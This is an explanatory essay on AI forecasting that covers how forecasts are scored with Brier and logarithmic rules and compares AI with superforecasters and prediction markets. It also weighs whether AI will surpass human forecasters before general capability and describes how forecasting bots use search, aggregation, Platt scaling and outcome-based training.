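# Superhuman AI forecasting before general capability, and its effects on decisions and institutional planning

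## How forecasts are made, scored and compared

Judgmental forecasting is the practice of gathering and weighing evidence to put probabilities on future events, such as an election result, a border clash or next month's inflation figure. Analysts, traders and officials have always done some of this, usually in words and without anyone keeping score. Over the past fifteen years, psychologists, online platforms and markets have kept score, and their records show that some people are reliably better at forecasting than others. AI forecasters, meaning systems built on a language model that give probabilities for future events, now answer the same kinds of question, and in 2026 the best of them became hard to tell apart from the best humans in accuracy. AI could surpass people at forecasting while still lagging them at most other work, and that would matter to anyone who uses probabilities to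 trade, plan or govern. Whether AI has already surpassed people depends on how forecasts are scored and which humans it is compared with.

### A question and its resolution

On 1 September 2011, the organisers of a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community asked volunteers whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. "Lethal" meant at least one civilian death. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the rate of such clashes in past four-month periods, and gradually lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman whom the South Korean coast guard had caught fishing illegally killed one of its officers with a piece of broken glass, and the question resolved yes (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical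 Forecasting Tournament*, 2014).

The question was well posed because it named an event, a deadline and a test for deciding whether the event had occurred. Resolving a question means deciding its answer from what happened, under rules written beforehand. Without such rules, people could argue for years about whether a stabbing during an arrest is a "confrontation". Rules do not end every dispute. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch complains about prediction markets that resolve on a technicality none of the bettors had in mind.

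One outcome cannot show whether a 20% forecast was bad, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Distinguishing a poor forecaster from an unlucky one requires a long run of questions.

Numbers convey the chance of a one-off event better than words do, though many people consider them falsely precise. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) recounts how the US joint chiefs of staff assessed the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. They thought it had roughly a 30% chance of success, and told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the assessment later explained that the chiefs had expected people to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy apparently understood it as more hopeful.

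### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, (f − o)², averaged over questions. The forecast f is a probability, and the outcome o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In an invented example, two forecasters, cautious Ana and bold Ben, each forecast three events.

| Event | Happened? | Ana's forecast | Squared gap | Ben's forecast | Squared gap |
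|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 2 | no | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| 3 | yes | 60% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.64 |
| Brier score | | | 0.08 | | 0.215 |

Ben was closer to the truth on two of the three events but scored much worse overall, because squaring the errors penalizes a confident miss heavily. Someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, not much worse than Ben.

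Many older papers add the squared errors for both outcomes, "happens" and "does not happen", which doubles every yes-or-no score and gives a scale from 0 to 2. On that scale, the tournament's trained teams averaged 1.44 on the China Sea question, or 0.72 if only one square is counted. The two versions are easy to mix up. For example, in a 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues write out both squares for a question about Bashar al-Assad's hold on Syria but give half their sum as the score.

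Few people find either version of the Brier score intuitive, because both use squared errors. In early 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute made the Brier Index the main measure on ForecastBench (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a running test of AI forecasters. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines the index as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Perfect forecasts score 100, and always forecasting 50% scores 50. Ana scores 71.7 and Ben 53.6.

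A forecaster would earn an index of 70 by giving 70% to every event that happened and 30% to every event that did not. This differs from the percentage of correct answers, since a forecaster who gave 51% and 49% instead would lean the right way every time but score only 51. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives ForecastBench scores of 68.9 for superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. Only about six points separate the public from the best humans, so a gap of one or two points is not small.

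The main alternative is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. It ranges from minus infinity to 0, and higher is better. Ben's 20% on the third event scores ln 0.2 = −1.61. At 1% he would have scored −4.61, nearly three times the loss, while his squared gap would have grown only from 0.64 to 0.98. At 0% he would have scored minus infinity, and his average would have stayed there however well he forecast later. The choice between the two rules depends on how much one minds a forecaster calling something impossible that then happens. It often makes little difference to who wins. In 2014 Mellers and colleagues reran their analysis with the logarithmic score, and their main results held.

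### Why honest forecasts score best

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set out the general theory. For the Brier score the demonstration takes one line. If Ana believes p and reports f, her expected score is

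p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when f = p. The last term does not depend on her report at all; it reflects the uncertainty of the event as she sees it.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but the plain distance between forecast and outcome is not. If Ana believes 70%, her expected distance is 0.42 if she reports 70% and only 0.30 if she reports 100%, so forecasters scored this way would learn to exaggerate. The Brier Index partly shares this fault, because on a single question it equals 100 minus the plain distance in percentage points. Kučinskas and colleagues first called it strictly proper, then withdrew the claim after readers objected. The distortion shrinks quickly as questions are added, and in their example with ten independent questions, the best report is already very close to the honest one. ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before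 converting them, so the conversion doesn't change the ranking.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. Tournament forecasters were mostly well calibrated, but did worst at the extreme. When they gave a probability of 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time.

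Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A useful forecaster also needs discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. The Brier score reflects both, since it equals calibration error, minus discrimination, plus a term for how variable the events are. The best forecasters stand out in discrimination. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) split up the scores of elite and ordinary teams and found nearly equal calibration errors (0.009 and 0.008), but higher discrimination in the elite teams (0.44 against 0.37).

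These numbers are hard to compare across different sets of questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise is unimpressive. Gneiting and Raftery allow direct comparison of scores only where the forecasters faced exactly the same situations, and Hatch would also require the same starting time and the same access to information. Published comparisons of AI with people often fail to meet at least one of these strict conditions.

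### Where the human standard comes from

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics in the 1980s, and in 2005 he reported on about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. The experts were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models. Harford describes their performance as barely better than that of dart-throwing chimps. That verdict calls for some caution because the experts took part anonymously, with no prize for winning, in a study that was not meant to draw out their best work (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014).

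From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the tournament that included the China Sea question. Five university-based teams competed for the lowest Brier score, and Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best combined forecasts beat the simple average of an untrained control group by 60%, and the other teams by 40%. During the tournament, the project also randomly assigned volunteers to different ways of working to estimate where the gains came from. Tetlock and colleagues credit roughly 10% to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, 10% to training (a module of about 45 minutes on base rates and common biases) and 10% to working in teams or markets instead of alone.

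A further 35% came from combining the forecasts in a better way than plain averaging. The project's method gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the result away from 50%. It did this because each person holds only part of the evidence. If many people with different evidence all say 70%, their combined evidence justifies a higher probability. The formula changes a combined forecast p to pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ). With a = 1.5, the value Atanasov and colleagues report for ordinary teams, 70% becomes 78%.

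After each year the project put its top 2% of forecasters in teams together and called them superforecasters. The first group was 60 people in five teams of twelve. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions, although some experts had expected their luck to run out. They also worked much harder than members of regular teams, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6. Their lead therefore reflects effort and good teammates as well as talent, and Tetlock and colleagues leave open how well they would have done without the flattering label.

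"Superforecaster" is now a trademark of the company Good Judgment. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, selects and pays its own top human forecasters, called Pro forecasters. Hatch, who writes for Good Judgment, insists that the two groups are not interchangeable. Hatch has a commercial interest in the distinction, but the groups did qualify by different routes, so an AI's result against one may not hold against the other.

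### What a market price means

In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Most readers take a price of $0.30 to mean a probability of about 30%. The economist Charles Manski questioned this in 2004. Suppose traders care only about expected profit and each stakes everything they have. At a price of $0.33, a buyer risks 33 cents per contract and a seller 67, so a buyer can take twice as many contracts as a seller with the same money, and the market balances only when sellers outnumber buyers two to one. Two-thirds of the traders then think the event is less than 33% likely, and the average belief of all traders could differ noticeably from the price.

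Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that most traders do not bet everything they have. Under one standard model of risk aversion, the price equals the traders' average belief, weighted by wealth. Under other plausible models, the price usually falls within a percentage point of the average belief, provided beliefs are not too widely spread. The gap is smallest for prices between 20 and 80 cents and largest near 0 and 100 cents, so a 3-cent price is a less reliable guide to average belief than a 50-cent one. These results concern how closely prices match traders' beliefs, which may be wrong.

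*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in markets or to state probabilities directly. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated forecasts, but more sophisticated averaging removes that advantage. In the tournament's last season, Atanasov and colleagues compared markets with teams on 136 questions, using the 0-to-2 scale. Superforecasters scored 0.173 in a market and 0.156 in teams, a statistical tie, while ordinary crowds more than three times as large scored 0.215 and 0.203. Superforecasters had some choice between market and team, which makes that comparison slightly less reliable, but who took part clearly mattered more than whether they used markets or teams.

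### What "superhuman" can mean

Superhuman forecasting means being reliably more accurate than the best humans, so the definition depends on which humans are meant. The lowest of the usual standards is the best individual forecasters. Even this is awkward to apply, because whoever wins a short tournament was probably lucky as well as skilled, so a fair comparison requires someone with a long record. The combined forecasts of the best teams of superforecasters or Pro forecasters are harder to beat, because pooling cancels many individual errors.

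Market prices are a third standard for judging AI forecasts, but it is uncertain how high a standard they set. Prices may be as accurate as the best teams' forecasts in a busy market full of skilled traders, but less accurate than a good amateur's in a thin one. Many traders also use computers, so prices don't reflect human judgment alone. Making money is also not the same as meeting this standard, because an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week, as Astral Codex Ten notes, and could profit from stale prices that any careful person would have spotted given the time.

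Much published work uses another benchmark, the combined forecast of everyone on a platform. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, from 2024, proposed calling an AI superhuman if it consistently beat that crowd on many randomly chosen questions. One reader objected that the crowd already outperforms nearly every person in it, and the company replied that a few keen individuals match it. Both can be true, which is a reason to state whom the AI was compared with each time instead of calling it "superhuman".

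Claims of parity need similar care. Parity means that a given test cannot distinguish a forecaster's accuracy from that of the best humans, and a weak test can miss large differences. FutureSearch examined a study that had declared a group of language models equivalent to a human crowd on 31 questions. The study counted any difference in Brier score up to 0.081 as equivalence. The crowd scored 0.19, so a forecaster who answered 50% to every question would also have counted as equivalent, with a score of 0.25 and a difference of only 0.06. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and acknowledges its interest in the matter, but the calculation is easy to check.

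General capability is the ability to do most cognitive work about as well as skilled people. A chess program is superhuman at chess but lacks general capability. Similarly, an AI forecaster could beat individuals, teams and markets and still need a person to notice what is worth asking and write a question that can be resolved. Hatch thinks this is often half the work in geopolitics and policy.

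## Whether AI can pass human forecasters before it matches people generally

AI could surpass people at forecasting before it matches them generally, as a computer did at chess in 1997, if forecasting mostly depends on things that computers do well. One reason to think it does is that forecasting, like chess, produces clear results. Once a question resolves, developers can score the forecast against the outcome, whatever anyone thought of the reasoning, and use the score as an objective signal for training an AI. Much professional work, such as drafting a strategy or advising a client, offers no such signal.

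An AI can also do far more research on each question. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that an AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he describes how Preseen's system read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. He thinks human forecasters often use judgment as a shortcut because they lack the time to look up a base rate (how often similar things have happened before) for every part of a question, which an AI has time to do. De Neufville has a commercial interest in this view, but a year earlier he thought that AI's poorer judgment would hold it back.

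An AI can answer the same question many times from a fresh start, and its developers can average the answers. People can't do this well because they remember their earlier answers. Averaging removes random variation between answers, so its value depends on how much of human forecasting error is random.

### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) estimated this from the Good Judgment Project's records. The paper explains its terms with a coin that is tossed twice. Forecasters give the probability that both tosses land heads, which is 25% if they know neither result. A forecaster who learns the first result should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. This variation comes from information, and it is correlated with the outcome. A forecaster who wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time would start at 36%, which is bias.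 A third forecaster mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one and also moves between 0% and 50%, but this variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

To apply this to real events, the model combines all the evidence for and against an event, including evidence that does not exist yet, into a single number. The event happens if that number is above zero. Each forecaster works from an imperfect version of the number. Bias is the average difference between the forecaster's number and the true one, information is how closely the two vary together, and noise is the remaining variation in the forecaster's number. Information ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 would allow perfect prediction, and noise has no upper limit.

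The researchers compared untrained individuals with superforecasters on 140 questions, using forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. Positive bias here means overestimating the chance that the status quo will change.

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 |

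According to the model, the superforecasters' expected score was 23.5% lower than the untrained group's because of less noise, 15.0% lower because of less bias and 8.1% lower because of better information. These shares add up to about 47%, but the actual score was about 58% lower, so the split is approximate. The researchers acknowledge that the model may also count as noise some systematic errors that it fails to capture. Noise still came out as the largest part of the difference in all six comparisons between groups. Removing all noise from an ordinary group would roughly halve its score, while removing all bias or supplying all the missing information would each cut it by about a quarter. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters' advantage comes more from discipline than from unusually clever readings of the news.

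This favors AI, since a computer can easily be consistent, but people can also reduce noise by averaging their forecasts. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, so a team of superforecasters that pools its forecasts already has much of this gain. Even a single superforecaster has limited room to improve this way. According to the model's formula, removing all of the superforecasters' remaining noise and bias would lower their expected score by only a little over a fifth. Averaging many answers from one AI also doesn't remove any bias that the answers share.

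An AI would probably need better information to beat the best human teams by a wide margin. The superforecasters' 0.60 was well short of 1, but the study cannot show how much of the missing evidence a more diligent forecaster could have found at the time and how much did not exist yet.

### The irreducible-error argument

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at geopolitical forecasting, especially when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that AI can far exceed people only at the few tasks where human limits matter a great deal, such as chess, where speed is decisive. Many other tasks, including geopolitical forecasting, have a high "irreducible error" from chance in the events themselves,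 and they think people are already close to the limit this sets on accuracy.

The expected Brier score makes the argument precise. For an event with true probability p and a forecast f, it is, as before,

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the forecaster's error, and skill can reduce it to zero. The second is the floor, which no forecaster can get below. Suppose half the questions in a set concern events with a 10% chance and half concern events with a 40% chance. The floor is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the first half and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the second, so it averages 0.165.

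| Forecaster | 10% events | 40% events | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true probabilities | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.165 |
| Always off by 10 points | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| Says 25% every time | 0.1125 | 0.2625 | 0.1875 |
| Says 50% every time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A forecaster whose estimates are always ten percentage points from the true probability achieves 88% of the possible improvement over answering 50% every time. No AI could beat that forecaster's Brier score by more than 0.01. On the Brier Index, the forecaster would score 58.2 and a perfect AI 59.4. If the best human teams are this accurate, AI might pass them with hardly anyone noticing.

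### Why the floor can move

The weak point is the phrase "true probability", because outside physics an event's probability depends on what the forecaster could know and when. In the coin example, the floor is 0.1875 before either toss, an average of 0.125 after seeing the first, and zero after seeing both. Nobody can average below 0.125 before the second toss, but a forecaster who hasn't heard the result of the first could improve on 0.1875 by learning it.

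The same thing can happen in the worked example. Suppose the 40% events are elections, and a forecaster who reads the local press can separate them into two equal groups with chances of 10% and 70%. The average chance is still 40%, but the floor for these elections falls from 0.24 to 0.15, and the floor for the whole set falls from 0.165 to 0.12. The forecaster who seemed perfect is now 0.045 above the floor, far more than the 0.01 that separated the top two rows of the table. In general, new information lowers the floor by the variance it creates in the correct probabilities.

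*Lawfare*'s *Myth of the AI Oracle* uses the Cuban missile crisis to warn about AI trained on historical data. Before the crisis, the United States went 38 days without flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba. Without photographs, CIA analysts relied on precedent and concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, because it had never done such a thing before. A photograph would have changed the probability enormously, while more careful study of Soviet history might only have made the analysts more confident in the wrong answer. The case also shows a limit to the advantage that de Neufville describes, since an AI that reads everything public can find an Ethiopian election result that busy people would miss but still lacks information that nobody has collected.

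The error that no forecaster can avoid also shrinks as an event approaches. A month before an election, some of the events that will decide it have not happened yet, but evidence accumulates as the date nears. An AI that can easily revise thousands of forecasts a day would benefit from this wherever scoring covers the whole life of a question, but not in a test where everyone forecasts once, at the same moment.

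So the formula alone cannot show that people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on trained teams already using nearly all the relevant evidence available. Nobody can check this directly, because we can observe whether a one-off event happens but not how probable it was. An AI that reliably and substantially beat the best teams would refute the claim. A long plateau in AI performance would support it, although AI developers could also have run out of ideas.

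### How much room is left

The writer and programmer Daniel Reeves accepts much of the argument about forecasting, but he expects AI to become only slightly better at it than the best humans. His *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026) compares most predictions people care about to forecasting next month's weather. Reeves and several co-authors had earlier tested prediction markets on American football, baseball and box-office takings. The markets' typical errors were only about 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models for sport, and about 6% smaller for films.

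Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) that sport is a poor guide. Leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a predictable contest. On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, the Pro forecasters beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, against 0.04 for the sports markets. The larger gain shows that geopolitics is more predictable than football, but not that anyone can improve on the Pros, and it may come partly from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

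Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters at about 70%, and tries to estimate how good it would get. On his scale, professional superforecasters score 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. If AI improved on the best humans by as much as markets improved on simple models in Reeves's study, it would reach 56. If it beat Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, by as much as Samotsvety beat earlier professionals, it would reach 65. He gets 85 from an analogy with chess, where the best programs can now give top players a handicap of more than two pawns. He describes these as rough calculations, done partly with AI help.

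He then translates them into a market price. If a market stood at 50% and the event was going to happen, the three imagined AIs would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%. These numbers look small because they are averages that include the AIs' misses. A calibrated forecaster that averages 54% on events that happen is sorting events priced at 50% into some with about a 64% chance and others with about a 36% chance. At 62%, the groups would be near 75% and 25%. An investor or a foreign ministry would pay a good deal for either forecaster. Reeves and Alexander could therefore both be roughly right about the numbers and still disagree about whether they count as "meaningfully" better.

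In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that Metaculus's Pro forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by a margin indistinguishable from chance. AI may have reached a ceiling near the human level, or it may be passing that level as it improves. De Neufville leans towards the second view because some of the remaining faults look easy to fix, such as AI agents' inability to open some web pages. Others, including overconfidence and mistakes with probability, are harder to fix.

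The prediction will also be hard to judge because of its wording. Narayanan and Kapoor allow the human teams "simple automated tools", and de Neufville says top forecasters already use AI for research. If the humans' tools include a language model, the comparison is no longer between people and AI, and the human side may keep up indefinitely.

Narayanan and Kapoor appear not to have replied to the year's forecasting results. They restated their wider thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), which also announced a book for 2027. In May 2026 their newsletter discussed government intervention in AI and Google's claims about its AI agents, but not the forecasting prediction.

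### The parallel prediction about persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. If that prediction proved wrong, it would cast doubt on their general view that people perform near the limit of what is possible in such fields, and so weaken their case about forecasting.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against elite debaters and then 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. They moved people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI moved them 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. In another experiment, AI also beat the canvassers at raising real donations to charity.

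The experiments do not refute the prediction itself. People give up nothing by changing an opinion, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to using donations as a test because people often give to charity voluntarily. A fair test would require persuading people to do something they would otherwise recognise as bad for them, which is difficult to arrange ethically. But the results do weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. If experienced professionals were close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, an AI should not have been able to nearly double their effect on attitudes. Part of the gap could be due to the contest taking place in writing, which may not suit people who persuade for a living by talking. The results bear only indirectly on forecasting. They suggest that long human experience at a task is weak evidence that there is little room to improve on human performance.

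### What "before" would mean

AI reached the top human level in other demanding intellectual skills before it did in forecasting. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that in November a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found while working with the company's model Claude. AI forecasters were then near parity with the best humans. In July, Reeves had already described AI as shooting past the best humans in much of mathematics and coding. Even Dan Schwarz, whose company FutureSearch sells AI forecasts, calls forecasting "a bit late to the game" in the interview *AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026).

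Schwarz's explanation is slow feedback. A program can check a formal proof or run code within minutes, while a forecast may take months to resolve. The result is also less informative than a proof check, which establishes whether the proof is correct. If an event given a 40% chance happens, the forecaster learns little about whether 40% was a good estimate.

Mathematics and coding are only part of general capability, so even if AI's forecasting lags behind its work in those fields, AI could pass human forecasters before it can do most other cognitive work. The answer depends on which kinds of forecasting count. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. But experts he consulted at the Forecasting Research Institute think it is still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, which estimate the chance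 of one event if another happens. Schwarz mentions an outstanding human forecaster who expects to lose to AI on ordinary near-term questions but to win easily in a world transformed by advanced AI, where precedents would be little help, though Schwarz doubts that this advantage would last.

If superhuman forecasting comes before general capability, people will have excellent probability estimates while they still mostly choose the questions and decide how to use the answers themselves. Institutions would have time to learn how far to trust the forecasts, and could use them to prepare for more capable AI. A high forecasting score would be poor evidence that the same system could run a company or a laboratory.

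If AI passes human forecasters at about the same time as it matches people generally, forecasting scores become a useful gauge of general progress. De Neufville already reasons somewhat like this, since AI's success with open mathematical problems helped convince him that it could forecast. But AI would spend hardly any time as only an adviser. If a system could predict a policy's effects better than any expert, it could probably draft the policy too, and governments would have to decide at the same time how much of each job to hand over.

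AI could also surpass people at forecasting last, or never clearly surpass them. If slow feedback is the reason, AI should catch up as developers find faster ways to train and test it. If the reason is a ceiling on forecasting accuracy, Reeves thinks AI will become "wildly superhuman at most things, just not forecasting in particular". Narayanan and Kapoor would then be right about geopolitical forecasting but wrong that it tells us much about AI's other abilities. Governments would face AI that outperformed people at science and engineering, but they could foresee its effects little better than today's best human teams could.

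## How AI forecasters are built

An AI forecaster usually starts as a general-purpose language model, whose knowledge stops where its training data ends. Developers can improve its forecasts by building a scaffold, a program around the model that makes it search for news, reason in steps and answer each question several times. They can also train the model on questions whose outcomes are already known, rewarding it for accurate probabilities. If either method improves forecasts a lot, AI could surpass human forecasters without models becoming more capable in general.

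### From question to probability

In its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file an S-1, the registration document for selling shares to the public, before 15 March. The simplest entrants were baseline bots that Metaculus ran itself. Each bot searched for news, then gave a model the question, the rules and the news in a prompt of about 30 lines. The model had to note the time left, the outcome if nothing changed and a scenario leading to each answer, and put extra weight on the status quo. Each bot did this five times and submitted a combined forecast.

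More elaborate systems divide the work into stages. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the investment firm Bridgewater. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reports the forecasting company Cassi's account of its own system. The maker of GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament, has published an outline of the bot.

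A system has to begin with the resolution rules. A company can send regulators a confidential draft before it files an S-1 publicly, so the OpenAI forecast depends on whether a draft counts. Mistakes at this stage can lose a bot many points. In a collection of advice that Metaculus published, one bot maker reported losing 90 points because the bot did not assume that the event had yet to happen. These are peer-score points, which compare a forecast with other entrants' forecasts on the same question. By comparison, the winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged about 19 per question. It opens the links named in the rules, takes screenshots and has a model read them.

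Cassi's system then generates sub-questions and search queries. For OpenAI, useful sub-questions would be whether the company has hired banks and how long companies usually take to file after hiring them. The system retrieves web pages and discards any that are irrelevant or out of date. GreeneiBot2 searches several news and research services in parallel. The AIA Forecaster uses ten agents, which are copies of the model that work separately. Each agent reads the results of one search before choosing the next.

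Alur and colleagues used questions from ForecastBench to compare ways of searching for information. The Brier score was 0.123 without search. With the better of two search services, it fell to 0.117 when the model wrote three queries in advance and to 0.114 when it could search adaptively. Search made a much larger difference in a live test in August 2025, more than a year after the model's knowledge cutoff. On 64 prediction-market questions that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

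Forecasting bots can do more research than reading the news. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 prizewinning bot builders for *Programming Prescience*. One builder described how a bot handled a question about how many cities there would be in a count. The bot loaded the relevant web page, took a screenshot, counted 29 dots and gave 29 cities a 90% probability.

The system also needs a base rate, such as how often companies in OpenAI's position file within two months. One bot maker had software supply the base rate before the model saw any news, and limited how far the model's forecast could move from it. They called this the single biggest improvement.

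### Combining forecasts

The same model can give quite different answers to one question because it finds different articles or uses a different base rate. In Alur and colleagues' tests, a single forecast scored 0.1182 on average and the mean of ten scored 0.1140, where lower is better. The median did equally well, and most of the improvement came from the first five forecasts.

Having a model judge the forecasts can easily do worse than averaging them. When a model read all ten and wrote its own forecast, it scored 0.1168 because it gave too much weight to outliers. When it had to pick the best of the ten, it scored 0.1191. Bridgewater instead uses a supervisor, another copy of the model that looks for disagreements among the ten forecasts and runs new searches to settle them. The supervisor's forecast replaces the average only when it reports high confidence in the change. This method scored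 0.1125, only 0.0015 better than averaging.

Even that small gain may not carry over to other systems. Murphy (2026) reports in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* that Bridgewater's way of combining forecasts did worse than a plain average in preliminary tests. The AI company xAI gave its Grok model search and a tool for running code, then averaged eight forecasts. Bastani and colleagues report that this tied with Cassi's much longer pipeline on ForecastBench. Cassi has since kept its overall design and refined how the system gathers and organises information, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

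Combining forecasts from different bots helps up to a point. In the spring tournament, Metaculus found that the best bot alone trailed the Pro forecasters' combined forecast by 4.5 points per question, while teams of the top two to ten bots trailed by about 2 points. Larger teams did worse, though the decline levelled off at around 50 bots. Metaculus added bots in order of rank, so the larger teams may have done worse because the added bots were weaker rather than because of team size.

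Some systems also draw on human forecasts. On questions from prediction platforms, Cassi's system compares its result with the market price, and a model reviews any large disagreement. This improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01, but it means the system partly relies on the people it is competing against. A model can also make the market's forecast worse. On 76 market questions, the price alone scored 0.096, while Alur and colleagues' model, without search, scored 0.116 on its own and 0.103 when shown the price. With search, the model scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it, both better than the price alone.

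### Platt scaling

The last stage, recalibration, adjusts the combined probability with a formula. The most common method is Platt scaling. Its simplest form is the formula that the Good Judgment Project applied to its crowd forecasts, which changes p to

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

The AIA Forecaster sets the exponent a to √3, about 1.73. A 70% forecast has odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Raising 2.33 to the power 1.73 gives new odds of 4.34, which is a probability of 4.34/5.34, or 81%. A 30% forecast becomes 19%, and a 50% forecast doesn't change.

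Alur and colleagues use the formula mainly because language models give probabilities too close to 50%. They suspect this comes from the stage of training that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. In one example, the model estimated the chance that Wikipedia would still list the swimmer César Cielo as holding a world record a month later. Its reasoning put the record's chance of surviving any given week above 99%, but its final forecast was 97%, partly to allow for a "Wikipedia-update" risk.

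Platt scaling lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 in Alur and colleagues' tests, a much larger improvement than the supervisor produced. But it also makes wrong forecasts worse. Moving a forecast from 70% to 81% improves the expected score only if such events happen more than about 76% of the time, halfway between the two numbers. Platt scaling would therefore make an already well-calibrated forecaster less accurate.

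Some newer models may be in that position. In a May 2026 review of the field, Metaculus reports that Platt scaling would have improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 in its early tournaments. Murphy later saw small gains for the model Kimi K2.5 but no clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cassi skips the step because it finds current models broadly well calibrated. Several bot makers in the spring tournament tried pushing forecasts towards 0% or 100% but gave it up. One complained that Claude Opus 4.6 was overconfident. That would call for the opposite correction, with a below 1. Developers therefore need to recheck a whenever they change models.

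### Training on outcomes

Developers can also change the model itself through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a high reward more likely. The model attempts a resolved question several times, using only information from before the outcome, and gives a probability each time. A program scores the attempts with a proper scoring rule and compares each score with the average across attempts.

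Suppose four attempts at forecasting an event gave it probabilities of 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%, and the event happened. If the reward is the negative Brier score, the rewards are −0.49, −0.25, −0.16 and −0.04, with an average of −0.235. Training then strengthens the reasoning that led to 60% and 80%, and weakens the reasoning that led to 30% and, very slightly, 50%.

On a single question, this rewards lucky guesses as much as good judgment. Over thousands of questions the luck averages out, and honest probabilities earn the most. A common version of the algorithm also divides the rewards by their spread within each group, which spoils this incentive. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that this step made probabilities too extreme, although the model's favoured outcome was right about as often as before.

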